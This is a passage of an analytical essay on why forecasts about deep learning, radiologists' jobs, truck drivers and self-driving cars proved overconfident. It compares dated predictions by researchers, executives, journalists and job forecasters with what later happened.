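Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu when he published his rule in 2016. In the wording Marcus quotes, Ng hedged several times, writing that AI could "probably" take over tasks that need under a second of a typical person's thinking, "either now or in the near future". He gave no date, so no one can check whether the forecast came true on time.

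It fairly described what deep networks then did well, which was to turn one input into one simple answer, such as a photograph into a label or a sound into a word. Most of what people recognize at a glance is of this kind. Such tasks also suit the method because a worker who needs only a second for each answer can produce training examples cheaply.

The rule leaves out how often the answer has to be right. Nobody is hurt if a phone puts the wrong name on a face in a holiday photograph. Driving demands far more accuracy, because it consists almost entirely of judgments that take less than a second, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. At one judgment a second, a system that gets 99.9 percent of them right still makes three or four mistakes an hour. Most would be harmless, because the next camera image usually corrects them, but a car without a driver has to avoid nearly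 all the dangerous ones.

By 2026 robotaxis were making these judgments well enough to carry passengers in parts of several cities, so the rule was right if ten years counts as the near future.

Some driving takes more than a second of thought. A police officer may wave traffic onto the wrong side of the road, or a driver may have to work out whether a lorry blocking the lane is parked or only waiting. Companies employ remote assistants for such moments. Ng's rule, read strictly, never covered them, so it did not promise driverless cars. A company cannot remove the driver until it has dealt with these few slow judgments as well as the quick ones. But someone who applied the rule to driving would have noticed that nearly every judgment was quick and concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

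Ng made a similar leap about radiology when he told *The Economist*, as quoted in Applied Radiology, that a highly trained radiologist might be "in greater danger" of losing his job to a machine than his own executive assistant. The comparison works only if the radiologist has a single task, unlike the assistant, who has many.

The rule has also failed as an upper limit. The time a person needs for a task was a reasonable guide to what the networks of 2016 could do, but AI systems now write programs and prove theorems that take people days or years.

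### The researchers who warned

Several prominent researchers said publicly that the claims had gone too far. *Beware the Hype of Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2017) reported the comments of two of them at a panel in San Francisco in June 2017. Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at Berkeley, said that deep learning could change the economy but "we are not there yet". He was harshest about chatbots, which he said performed parlour tricks and "can't say anything true about the real world". Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, complained that everyone talked about its success while "we hardly talk about the failures". She was still confident that AI would eventually reach every industry.

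Jordan was right about the chatbots of 2017, but he was wrong to think human language too complex for deep learning to master. The chatbots that now converse fluently are deep networks. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, argued on the same panel that deep learning would keep advancing as computing hardware did, which was a better forecast of the next nine years than Jordan's.

Marcus published the most detailed warning in January 2018. He thought deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten weaknesses, including its need for huge numbers of examples. To show that people can learn a concept from a single definition, he made up the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A reader who sees that definition knows at once whether she has any schmisters. Networks at the time had no way to learn like this. He also argued that they treated sentences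 as flat strings of words and missed how clauses nest inside one another.

Deep learning did not hit the wall that Marcus warned of. Language models can use a new word correctly after a single definition, and they handle nested clauses well. His warning that networks do badly on cases unlike their training data has held up better. Hospitals found this problem when they tried software trained on another hospital's images.

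François Chollet of Google, who wrote a widely used deep learning program, also expected a slowdown. He said in December 2017 that progress in vision and speech was reaching diminishing returns. In a 2017 paper that Marcus also quotes, Hinton and his co-authors warned that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, might suffer from "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise", because they had trouble recognizing objects from new viewpoints. The paper appeared within about a year of Hinton calling the technology's victory over radiologists obvious.

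Jordan and Marcus warned mainly about the limits of the networks, and they were partly wrong about those limits. As reported, none of these warnings addressed what radiologists or drivers do at work, though Hinton's main mistake was about radiologists' work.

### Explanations for the overconfidence

In Normal Tech's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to the field's history. They write that neural network researchers spent decades hearing that their method could not work and then proved the doubters wrong. When a doctor or a social worker now says that some task is beyond AI, the researchers tend to regard that person as another uninformed outsider.

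The conference in Toronto offers some support for this. Ontario's premier thanked Hinton, Bengio and Sutton there for persevering when others considered them "the lunatic fringe", and the audience gave them a standing ovation. Someone with that experience might naturally discount objections from hospital doctors.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that people in the field see experts in other subjects mainly as data labelers. They compare a technologist who announces the end of a profession to an inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers. They concede that ignoring experts has sometimes worked, as in speech recognition, where programs improved as engineers relied less on linguists. Third, they argue that machine learning developed in advertising and online recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so its practitioners rarely had to deal with the long tail of unusual cases that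 delays most engineering products.

Their evidence comes mostly from their own conversations with researchers, plus a few studies by others. They later added a note admitting that they had oversimplified a paragraph on whether researchers think AI can predict the future. Hinton's story about his former student is better evidence that researchers neglected other people's expertise than anything in the article. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI researcher in San Francisco, makes the same criticism in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, saying the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

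*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, criticized four habits in research writing: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change to a system produced the improvement, using mathematics to impress, and choosing technical terms that suggest human abilities. One of its examples was a 2017 claim of "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that labelling a fixed set of test photographs is a different task from a dermatologist's work. They supported each criticism with examples from papers but did not measure how common the habits were or how much they inflated expectations.

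Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, also places much of the responsibility for hype on researchers. She defines hype as any claim about performance or ability that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. She attributes it mainly to researchers developing systems in artificial conditions, testing them on data unlike what the systems will meet in use, and seldom reporting how uncertain the results are. She adds that private companies fund much of the field and want quick results, which rewards people who exaggerate the speed and novelty of their work.

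Thais relies on published studies more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and some give strong evidence on individual points, such as the failure of medical software to transfer between hospitals. None of the studies she cites compares the forecasts of researchers who had more of these habits with those of researchers who had fewer. Her article also makes the opposite error of understating progress. More than three years after Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public, she wrote that only a handful of prototype driverless vehicles had been tested on public roads.

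None of these explanations fully accounts for the researchers who gave warnings. Li and Chollet worked in the same field, wrote papers under the same pressures and depended on the same benchmarks, yet they were more cautious. The culture of the field probably made overconfidence easier but not inevitable. Much of Hinton's forecast can be explained more simply by the fact that the one radiologist he knew well only read scans.

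### Money and good intentions

Hinton, Ng and the conference's host all had interests that favoured optimism. Hinton was dividing his time between the university and Google when he gave his advice, and Google was developing networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The host, the Creative Destruction Lab, was home to 50 AI startups. Ng's employer, Baidu, was developing driverless cars, and in 2017 he joined the board of Drive.ai, a driverless car startup.

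But both the optimists and the people who warned had commercial ties. Li ran machine learning at Google's cloud business when she complained about hype, and Chollet also worked for Google. Marcus had sold his AI startup to Uber, which was spending heavily on driverless cars.

Hinton also had personal reasons to want better diagnosis. His first wife had died of ovarian cancer, according to the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*. Mukherjee, quoted in Health Imaging's *AI think piece*, said doctors later found advanced pancreatic cancer in another of Hinton's wives while Hinton was working on deep learning. The possible benefit is large, since people make errors in 3 to 5 percent of diagnostic images, or about 40 million a year worldwide, by one estimate in Knowable Magazine.

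Geoffrey Hinton's later conduct also suggests that he was sincere. He left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI, and he still expects it to take over reading scans, though he no longer has an employer who gains from his saying so. Telling a hospital audience that their colleagues were obsolete was also unlikely to help sell them software.

Hinton was well-meaning, but he gave career advice to a whole profession without finding out what radiologists did, which he could have learned from a few conversations with them. There is less evidence about Ng's motives. His rule was more cautious than Hinton's forecast, and he had more to gain from driverless cars, but neither fact shows what he believed.

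## How the press, job forecasters and critics spread the claims

As other people repeated Hinton's forecast about radiologists, they dropped its outer limit of ten years. Forecasts about self-driving cars lost their conditions in the same way, sometimes within days. Critics of self-driving cars often helped spread the forecasts by warning about the cars' effects without asking whether the cars would work.

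### A Toyota announcement and its headline

On 6 October 2015, Toyota presented Highway Teammate, a Lexus modified to drive itself on motorways. Toyota (2015) said in its press release that it aimed to launch "related products by around 2020". The driver would pass a toll gate, enter the ramp and switch the system on. Using highly accurate maps, the car would then merge, change lanes and keep its distance from other vehicles until the exit ramp. Toyota had been testing the car on Tokyo's Shuto Expressway.

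Two days later the news reached Irish readers as TechCentral.ie's *Toyota to mass produce self-driving car by 2020* (2015).

| In Toyota's release | In the headline |
|---|---|
| "related products" | "self-driving car" |
| "around 2020" | "by 2020" |
| an aim to launch products | mass production |
| motorways only, once the driver switches the system on | no conditions |

The article under the headline did describe the motorway trials. But it listed Toyota's plan beside Google's test cars, a Tesla that would drive itself on motorways and the cars General Motors was using to shuttle workers around a research site, and it gave little sign of how much these projects differed. Hsu was more careful below the headline in *Toyota Becomes Largest Car Company to Test Driverless Cars on Public Roads*. He reported that Toyota had generally meant its systems to assist drivers rather than replace them,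 and that its officials thought fully autonomous mass-market cars might have to wait for cheaper sensors.

Toyota was partly to blame for the confusion. In its press release, it compared the driver and car to close friends who watch over each other, but it did not specify whether the driver would have to keep watching the road, which is the difference between level 2 and level 3 automation.

Toyota launched the product in Japan in April 2021 as Advanced Drive, first on the Lexus LS and later that month on the Mirai (Toyota, 2021). Toyota classes it as level 2. The forecast was right or nearly right as worded in the press release, but completely wrong as worded in the headline.

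### Ten million "self-driving" cars

Mitchell lists Business Insider's forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 among failed predictions. According to The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*, Business Insider counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer with "limited or no driver interaction". That definition covered features already on sale from Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti. Business Insider expected fully autonomous cars in 2019, but with a person still behind the wheel for legal reasons, and did not expect large numbers of cars with no driver until well after 2020.

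A careful reader could have spotted the problem with Business Insider's forecast by checking its arithmetic. It predicted growth of 134 percent a year, which multiplies the number of cars by about 70 over five years (2.34⁵). To reach roughly 10 million cars in 2020, the forecast must have started from about 140,000 in 2015. There were nowhere near that many driverless cars then, so the starting figure makes sense only as a count of ordinary cars with driver assistance.

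In February 2017, the World Economic Forum (2017) repeated the 10 million figure without the definition, though it added that a lot of development was still needed. A year later, Stanford Magazine put the number in the title of an article, *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* (2018). The first person the article mentions is Stephen Zoepf, head of Stanford's automotive research centre, who had bet $500 that even in May 2024 no commercially available car would take him across Las Vegas without human intervention.

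By 2020, carmakers were selling millions of ordinary cars a year that could steer and keep their distance under a driver's supervision, so Business Insider's forecast may have come true under its own loose definition of a self-driving car. Mitchell is right that it failed in the sense most readers would have understood, but she too quotes the headline without the definition.

The hype also influenced the carmakers themselves. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* recalls a 2015 headline from *The Observer*, "From 2020 you will become a permanent back-seat driver", and blames the carmakers' promises on a fear of missing out, which they picked up from Californian technology firms and which consultants spread. Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, wrote that people had told car executives "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs, until it wore them down. His account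 is an impression, not a measurement, but it would explain why companies were slow to correct headlines that made them look modern.

### What the content studies measured

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) is the longest study of how the press covered AI. Fast and Horvitz, who worked at Stanford and Microsoft, collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked specific hopes and fears.

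In a study of thirty years of press coverage, the number of articles about AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Two to three times as many articles were optimistic as pessimistic, including during the boom. "Driverless vehicles" was among the topics most closely tied to AI between 2010 and 2015. Fears about jobs increased sharply in the last years of the study, while hopes that AI would make work easier became less common. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988, at the start of an AI winter, and then became less common, apart from an uptick near the end of the study.

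The finding about overall tone is fairly reliable, though the workers agreed only 70 percent of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic. The counts of particular fears are less reliable, because a paragraph was included if even one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked the paragraphs marked for concern about military uses of AI, about a fifth did not express that concern.

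Tone is also a poor measure of exaggeration. An article warning that machines will take every driving job may assume just as much about what the machines can do as one welcoming the change. The two articles are opposites on Fast and Horvitz's scale, but either could lead a reader to believe that driverless lorries were about to arrive.

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, published in December 2018, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles took a company's product, announcement or initiative as their starting point. The Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) adds that 12 percent of articles mentioned Elon Musk, and that journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem.

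Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that 33 percent of sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities. The Oxford Martin School changed this finding slightly in its press release, giving the figure as 33 percent of articles. These are different quantities because one article can quote several people.

Companies were building most of the new AI products in 2018, so even accurate reporting would have featured them heavily. A high share of company news is therefore not proof of hype. The problem was that few articles tested the companies' claims. J. Scott Brennen, the lead author, pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting, which leave fewer journalists able to test such claims.

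Nielsen reports that many computer scientists complain privately about relentlessly negative stories on killer robots, and Lipton, the critic of careless research writing, called the coverage "sensationalised crap". Such stories exist, but a review of 30 studies, cited by Nielsen, found that coverage mostly evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms. Product announcements still draw attention to driverless cars. JRC (2026), a study from the European Commission's research service, found 2,921 articles on autonomous vehicles in EU media in 2024 and 2025. Coverage had one of its main peaks in October 2024, when Musk announced Tesla's Cybercab.

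### How 70 labels became 47 percent

Two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Their estimate became the most widely repeated number in the debate about jobs.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne began with 702 occupations from a US government database of job tasks and required abilities. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 of these occupations 1 if, given enough data, the latest computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in the job, and 0 if it could not. They chose occupations whose labels they felt sure about.

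Next they took nine scores from the database for abilities and conditions they thought would make a job hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation, and caring for others. They used the 70 labelled jobs to train a statistical program to predict the labels from these scores. The program then gave all 702 occupations a probability p, which was close to 1 for jobs whose scores resembled those of the jobs labelled 1. Heavy truck drivers got 0.79, taxi drivers 0.89 and light delivery drivers 0.69.

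Finally, Frey and Osborne called every occupation above 0.7 "high risk" and added up the people working in them:

share at high risk = employment in occupations with p > 0.7 ÷ total employment = 47%

Every heavy truck driver therefore counts towards the 47 percent and no light delivery driver does, although their probabilities differ by only 0.1. p is closer to the chance that the workshop participants would have labelled an occupation automatable than to the chance that a worker loses a job. When Frey and Osborne hid half of the labels, the program predicted them well. This showed that it had captured the experts' judgement, but not whether the experts were right about what machines could do.

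Frey and Osborne based that judgement partly on the driverless car. They pointed out that in 2004 two economists had named a left turn across oncoming traffic as a task that would be very hard to automate, and that six years later Google announced cars that could drive themselves in traffic. This was fair evidence that the range of tasks that could be automated was growing, but the test cars still had an engineer on board and had not yet replaced any drivers.

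The two researchers wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they had not tried to estimate how many would actually be automated, since that also depended on wages, regulation and politics. Those who cited the figure seldom mentioned these qualifications. In 2015 the BBC published an online calculator, based on related work by the same researchers, that let readers enter a job title and see how likely it was to be automated within the next two decades.

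A more basic weakness of Frey and Osborne's estimate is that it treats an occupation as one thing that a machine either can or cannot do, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists did. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers do, which varies a good deal among people with the same job title, and estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They still relied on Frey and Osborne's judgements about what machines could do, so most of the gap between the two estimates came from how the teams described jobs rather than from disagreement about technology.

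### The fear for truck drivers

Truck drivers became the standard example of workers about to lose their jobs. Stanford Magazine wrote that trucking could be the industry hit hardest. It gave the trade association's figure of 3.5 million American truck drivers and added that truck, delivery and tractor driving was the most common job in 29 states in 2014. That ranking depends partly on how statisticians sort jobs. The American public radio network NPR, which published a popular map of such data in 2015, explained that the government puts all truck and delivery drivers in one category but splits teachers, for example, into several.

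In December 2016, White House economists estimated, without giving a date, that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. In 2018, Andrew Yang, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for president, told the *New York Times* that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years and that this would be enough to cause riots.

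The number of heavy truck drivers in the US has since risen by more than a quarter, from about 1.6 million in 2013 to just over 2 million in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. (The trade association's larger figure includes other kinds of driver.) Automation had hardly been tried on these jobs by then, so the rise is no evidence that they are safe from it. The American company Aurora did not begin hauling freight on public highways in Texas without a driver until 2025.

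Yang's forecast failed. It is too early to fully judge Frey and Osborne's, because their "decade or two" runs to 2033, and AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2027 as their median date for a machine that could drive a truck. But a young person who avoided truck driving in 2016 for fear of robots gave up at least ten years of wages from a job that robots had not taken over.

### Vinsel's "criti-hype"

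Lee Vinsel, who teaches the social study of technology at Virginia Tech, thinks critics share the blame for scares like this one. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, he describes writers who accept a company's account of what its product will do but predict a catastrophe instead of a revolution. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, credits him with the term "criti-hype" for this kind of writing.

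Belshaw came across the term through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps trying to sell to investors. If Facebook tells investors that its advertising is irresistible, a critic who warns that the advertising controls people's minds supports that sales pitch. The critic would do better to ask for evidence that the advertising works that well.

Ethicists and journalists spent years discussing whether a driverless car should swerve to spare a cyclist if that put its own passengers at greater risk. Stanford Magazine describes surveys from 2016 in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good but did not want to buy one. The dilemma assumes that the car has already recognized the cyclist and predicted the outcome of each manoeuvre, so that only the moral choice remains. Engineers were still working on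 recognition and prediction in 2016.

The same article contains criticism that assumed much less. Wendy Ju, who studies how people interact with machines, was asking how quickly a person can take over from an automated car in an emergency and why people get so sleepy in the simulator. Those questions applied to cars already on the road. The article appeared in March 2018, the month Uber's safety driver failed to prevent the fatal crash in Tempe.

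NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel argued that scholars who publicly deplore the harms of technology often study the latest hyped product, which few people use yet and which cannot be causing those harms. In the late 2010s, more than 35,000 people a year died on American roads, nearly all of them in crashes of ordinary cars.

Vinsel argues mostly from examples, so nobody knows how much critics added to expectations that companies and the press were already raising. But his argument addresses how worried articles affect expectations, which the content studies leave open. If worried articles inflate expectations as much as hopeful ones, the growing fear about jobs that Fast and Horvitz measured was not a sign that readers were becoming more sceptical of the technology.

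### Warning before the date is known

A defender of the early warnings can cite the British scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to control while it is new, when its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are plain, companies and customers depend on the technology, and it is often too late to change it easily. Lawmakers also needed time to settle questions that would arise whether robotaxis came in 2020 or 2030. Stanford Magazine reported that by January 2018, 27 states had passed laws or issued executive orders on autonomous vehicles, but legislatures had not settled who would be liable in a crash or how to inspect the cars.

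Whether an early warning helps depends largely on what people do about it. Liability rules take little effort to prepare and remain useful even if the cars arrive ten years late. Advice to leave or avoid a trade is harmful if the date is wrong, as the shortage of radiologists shows. The warnings about truck drivers would have been a sound reason to plan for retraining if they had kept the condition "if the trucks work". They did harm when people took them to mean unemployment within a few years.

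Another difficulty with Vinsel's argument is that critics often cannot tell in advance which promises are empty. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea of criti-hype to warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and suggests that such talk comes from people with something to sell. Some of them do, but their motives don't settle whether the danger is real. Thais, who draws on Vinsel, wrote in 2024 that the proven abilities of language models gave little support to the claim that they would transform internet search. Search engines now answer many queries with text written by a language model, so it was useful for critics to take that claim seriously and ask early how it would affect publishers.

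## The dated forecasts for self-driving cars and their outcomes

Headlines often dropped the conditions attached to forecasts, so a fair score has to start from what the executives themselves said, which can be hard to establish. In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on driverless cars at Google's headquarters, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience that they could count on one hand the years until "ordinary people can experience this". MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* later reported this as a promise that the cars would be available to everyone in five years. Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that collected such predictions from the press, listed it as a plan to have Google's cars on the market by 2018.

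Brin's own words came closest to what happened. In April 2017 Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, began offering rides to selected residents of Phoenix with a test driver at the wheel. If that counts as the experience he meant, his forecast came true five months before its deadline. If he meant a car with nobody in the driver's seat, the public could not ride in one until October 2020. If he meant a car people could buy, Waymo still does not sell one.

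### Twelve forecasts from 2012 to 2018

| Speaker | Date | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | Sept 2012 | "Ordinary people" experience driverless cars | 2017 | Rides with a test driver in 2017, without one in 2020 |
| Andy Palmer, Nissan | Aug 2013 | Fully autonomous cars on sale, able to handle city traffic | 2020 | Missed, and still not on sale |
| Dieter Zetsche, Daimler | Jan 2014 | Cars that need no human intervention could be on the market | 2025 | Only as robotaxis, from other companies |
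| Chris Urmson, Google | Mar 2015 | His son, then 11, would not need a driving licence | 2019 | Missed |
| Harald Krüger, BMW | May 2016 | A self-driving electric car, the iNext | 2021 | Car on sale in 2021, with driver assistance only |
| nuTonomy, a startup | Aug 2016 | Driverless taxis in Singapore, then in ten cities | 2018, 2020 | Missed both |
| Mark Fields, Ford | Aug 2016 | Driverless taxis with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Missed; Ford gave up the project in 2022 |
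| John Zimmer, Lyft | Sept 2016 | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Gill Pratt, Toyota | Jan 2017 | Nobody is close to level 5 | No date | Still true in December 2026 |
| Takahiro Hachigo, Honda | June 2017 | Level 3 driving on motorways | 2020 | March 2021, in slow traffic only |
| General Motors, for Cruise | Nov 2017 | A robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco from June 2022 |
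| Waymo | Mar 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | Missed; 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |

Several forecasts put self-driving cars five years away. Brin gave that figure in 2012, Fields in early 2015 and again in 2016, and Zimmer a month after Fields's second forecast. According to MIT Technology Review, Google also gave it in 2015. Carmakers need about five years to develop a new model, so the figure may have come more from their product schedules than from an estimate of how much research remained.

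MIT Technology Review thought it significant that established carmakers had joined Silicon Valley in naming dates, because they knew how to mass-produce cars and had the most to lose. That was a reasonable inference in 2016, but a carmaker's experience helps mainly with building the vehicle. BMW put the iNext on sale in the year it had promised (under the name iX), but without the self-driving software, which it had no similar record of producing.

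Waymo's figure of a million trips a day was a maximum and hardly realistic. Each car would have had to make 50 trips a day, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, with no time for charging or cleaning. Waymo announced the plan nine days after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Zimmer made the most extreme forecast, predicting in the same essay that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025.

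In 2018 the accounting firm BDO averaged the dates that companies had given for self-driving cars. *New study by BDO shows when driverless cars will arrive* (Robotics and Automation News, 2018) reported an average date of 11 June 2021 for carmakers and 14 March 2020 for ride-hailing firms and technology suppliers. These averages were flawed because the companies were forecasting different things.

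Route Fifty (2017) had collected their definitions a year earlier. Toyota used "autonomous" only for its motorway system, whereas Nissan used it for a car that could handle city junctions and heavy traffic. Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault and Nissan, distinguished the autonomous car, which evidently still had a driver, from the driverless car. He expected "the autonomous car in urban conditions" in 2020 and "the driverless car" probably in 2025, according to VentureBeat's *self driving car timeline for 11 top automakers*.

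Ghosn also forecast the intermediate steps, with the car handling a single motorway lane, then several lanes, then city streets, all before 2020. He was right about the steps that engineers could reach by improving driver assistance. Nissan sold a single-lane system in Japan from 2016 and a multi-lane one from 2019, both at level 2. City driving did not follow in 2020, and neither did the driverless car in 2025.

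### Forecasts that were cautious or nearly right

Pratt gave his warning at CES, a Las Vegas trade show where his competitors were announcing dates. He said that level 5 was far off, and that companies hoping to have autonomous vehicles on the road by the early 2020s probably meant level 4, with limits on area, speed, time of day and weather. Robotaxis arrived under roughly those limits. In 2019, according to Brooks (2020), Waymo's cars in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, did not operate in the rain.

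Urmson, who led Google's car project, had also become more careful by then. In March 2016, a year after the remark about his son, he told an audience in Texas that newspapers put the technology three to thirty years away, and that "honestly, it's a bit of both". He expected the cars to appear first where the weather was good and the roads were easy, and then to spread gradually. Between three and four years later, the first driverless rides began for a few approved passengers in Phoenix, which is dry and has wide streets on a grid. Snowy cities still had no driverless rides at the start of 2026. Urmson's forecast was about the best that any executive in the field made, but it attracted much less attention than his remark about his son.

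Honda missed its date by about two months. Its Legend went on lease in Japan in March 2021 with a level 3 system that let the driver look away from the road. The system worked only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 50 kilometres per hour, and Honda built 100 of the cars, a much smaller product than "motorway driving" suggests. Honda also missed its further aim of level 4 in private cars by around 2025.

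Some of the longest-range forecasts have not yet come due. In February 2013 Robert Hartwig, who headed an American insurance institute, estimated that truly autonomous vehicles would take another 15 to 20 years to populate the roads (2028 to 2033). Travis Kalanick of Uber suggested in 2015 that his company's fleet would be driverless by 2030. Hartwig's forecast looks possible if "populate" means being a common sight in large cities. Kalanick's looks very unlikely, since human drivers still provide nearly all Uber rides.

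Companies that already operate driverless cars have made more accurate short-term forecasts. Waymo said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. Such forecasts are easier to meet because the company is repeating a process it has already used to remove the driver in other cities.

### From a car that goes anywhere to a taxi in a mapped area

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that people first imagined the self-driving car as a family car that would go where its owner told it, with nobody driving on board or remotely. Today, he writes, the term refers to taxi services that feel like Uber or Lyft but have no human driver. He expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to change in the same way, as the robots gradually acquire wheels and lose fingers but keep the name.

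Ford, General Motors and Waymo narrowed their promises from private cars to taxi services before the original dates arrived. In 2013, Nissan promised a private car, but by August 2016 Ford was promising taxis for fleets and telling the public that it would have to wait several more years to buy a self-driving car. General Motors and Waymo also announced taxi services, in 2017 and 2018. Ford and General Motors then missed their narrower targets too. Many people still thought of the product as a family car.

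Engineers had good reasons to prefer the taxi. A private buyer wants to travel to other states and would have little use for a car that could not leave Chandler, while a taxi passenger only needs the car to complete one trip. The operator can map one district in detail, keep the fleet at the depot in bad weather and add streets as the software improves. Expensive sensors also pay for themselves sooner on a car that carries passengers all day.

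A limited robotaxi service is a real product, but it fulfils only some of the hopes people had for self-driving cars. Urmson's son would still need a licence to drive to a town without robotaxis. Zimmer's forecast about car ownership depended on robotaxis being cheap and plentiful across whole cities, which requires scale as well as technology.

Whether a forecast counts as correct depends more on the definition of "self-driving" than on the exact timing. For example, if one robotaxi service with a small territory is enough, Waymo fulfilled the forecast of "self-driving cars by 2020" about twelve weeks before the deadline. If the forecast means a car that people can buy and sleep in while it drives, even within a limited area, it is six years overdue. If it means level 5, no company has a car that qualifies yet.

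### Brooks's table of twenty forecasts

By 2025 few people in the industry denied that the forecasts had been too early. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) concedes that large-scale rollout will be slower than people once expected. Eight years earlier, the Forum had repeated the figure of 10 million self-driving cars.

Since before 2020, Brooks has shown audiences a slide of twenty forecasts for self-driving cars, which he took from a web page as it stood on 27 March 2017. He marks each forecast when its year passes and uses orange arrows to show where a company later retracted or postponed its date, as Daimler did when its new chief executive announced a "reality check" in November 2019. By January 2026, eighteen of the twenty forecasts were due, and Brooks says none has come true, even late.

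His source was almost certainly Driverless Future, since its entries and their order fit what he describes. That page now lists 26 forecasts, 23 of them due by the end of 2025, so we can repeat his count with a more lenient rule. Under this rule, a forecast passes if members of the public could ride in a robotaxi, even in a limited area, by the end of the year named. If the forecast was about the speaker's own company, that company must have run the service, but for a general forecast anyone's service counts.

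Six of the 23 then pass:

- Justin Rattner of Intel said in 2012 that driverless cars would be available within ten years.
- Zetsche said in 2014 that they could be on the market by 2025.
- Fields said in February 2015 that they would be on the market within five years, though not necessarily from Ford. (He passes for 2020 as a whole, but Waymo opened to the public eight months after his five years ran out.)
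- Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, expected level 4 vehicles by 2020.
- Richard Holman of General Motors said in 2016 that most of the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in October 2017 that they were no more than four years away.

Three more forecasts are arguable. A Volkswagen executive expected some company to put the first self-driving cars on the market by 2019. That year Waymo carried some passengers in Chandler with nobody at the wheel, but only people it had approved in advance. The US transport secretary expected driverless cars "all over the world" by 2025, and by then they were running in some cities of a few countries. Jaguar Land Rover's research director said in 2014 that fully autonomous driving would happen for his company within ten years. By 2024 driverless Jaguars were carrying passengers around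 San Francisco, but they used Waymo's driving system.

The other fourteen forecasts failed. In January 2016, Andrew Ng expected a large number of self-driving cars on the road within three years and mass production in full swing by 2021. Audi had said that its next A8 would be fully autonomous in 2017. The car appeared that year with hardware for level 3 driving in traffic jams, but Audi never switched the feature on for customers.

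Huang made his forecast after Brooks took his snapshot, and Rattner's was probably among the oldest entries, which did not fit on the slide. That would leave about four passes among the eighteen forecasts Brooks listed. If a robotaxi counts, his "none" is too harsh, though the score is still poor.

In all six forecasts that pass, the speaker predicted when such cars would exist somewhere, without promising that his own company would build them. Nearly all of the fourteen failures concerned the speaker's own product. A general forecast is easier to meet because only one of dozens of companies has to succeed. The defence that critics judge the companies by a definition they never accepted is also weakened, because Ford and nuTonomy promised taxis only in limited areas and missed their dates even by that easier definition. So did General Motors, with a November 2017 forecast that is not on the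 list.

Brooks would reject the more lenient rule because he argues that robotaxis fall somewhat short of level 4, since they rely on remote human help when they get stuck. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also blocked several junctions. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that a backlog of these requests had built up.

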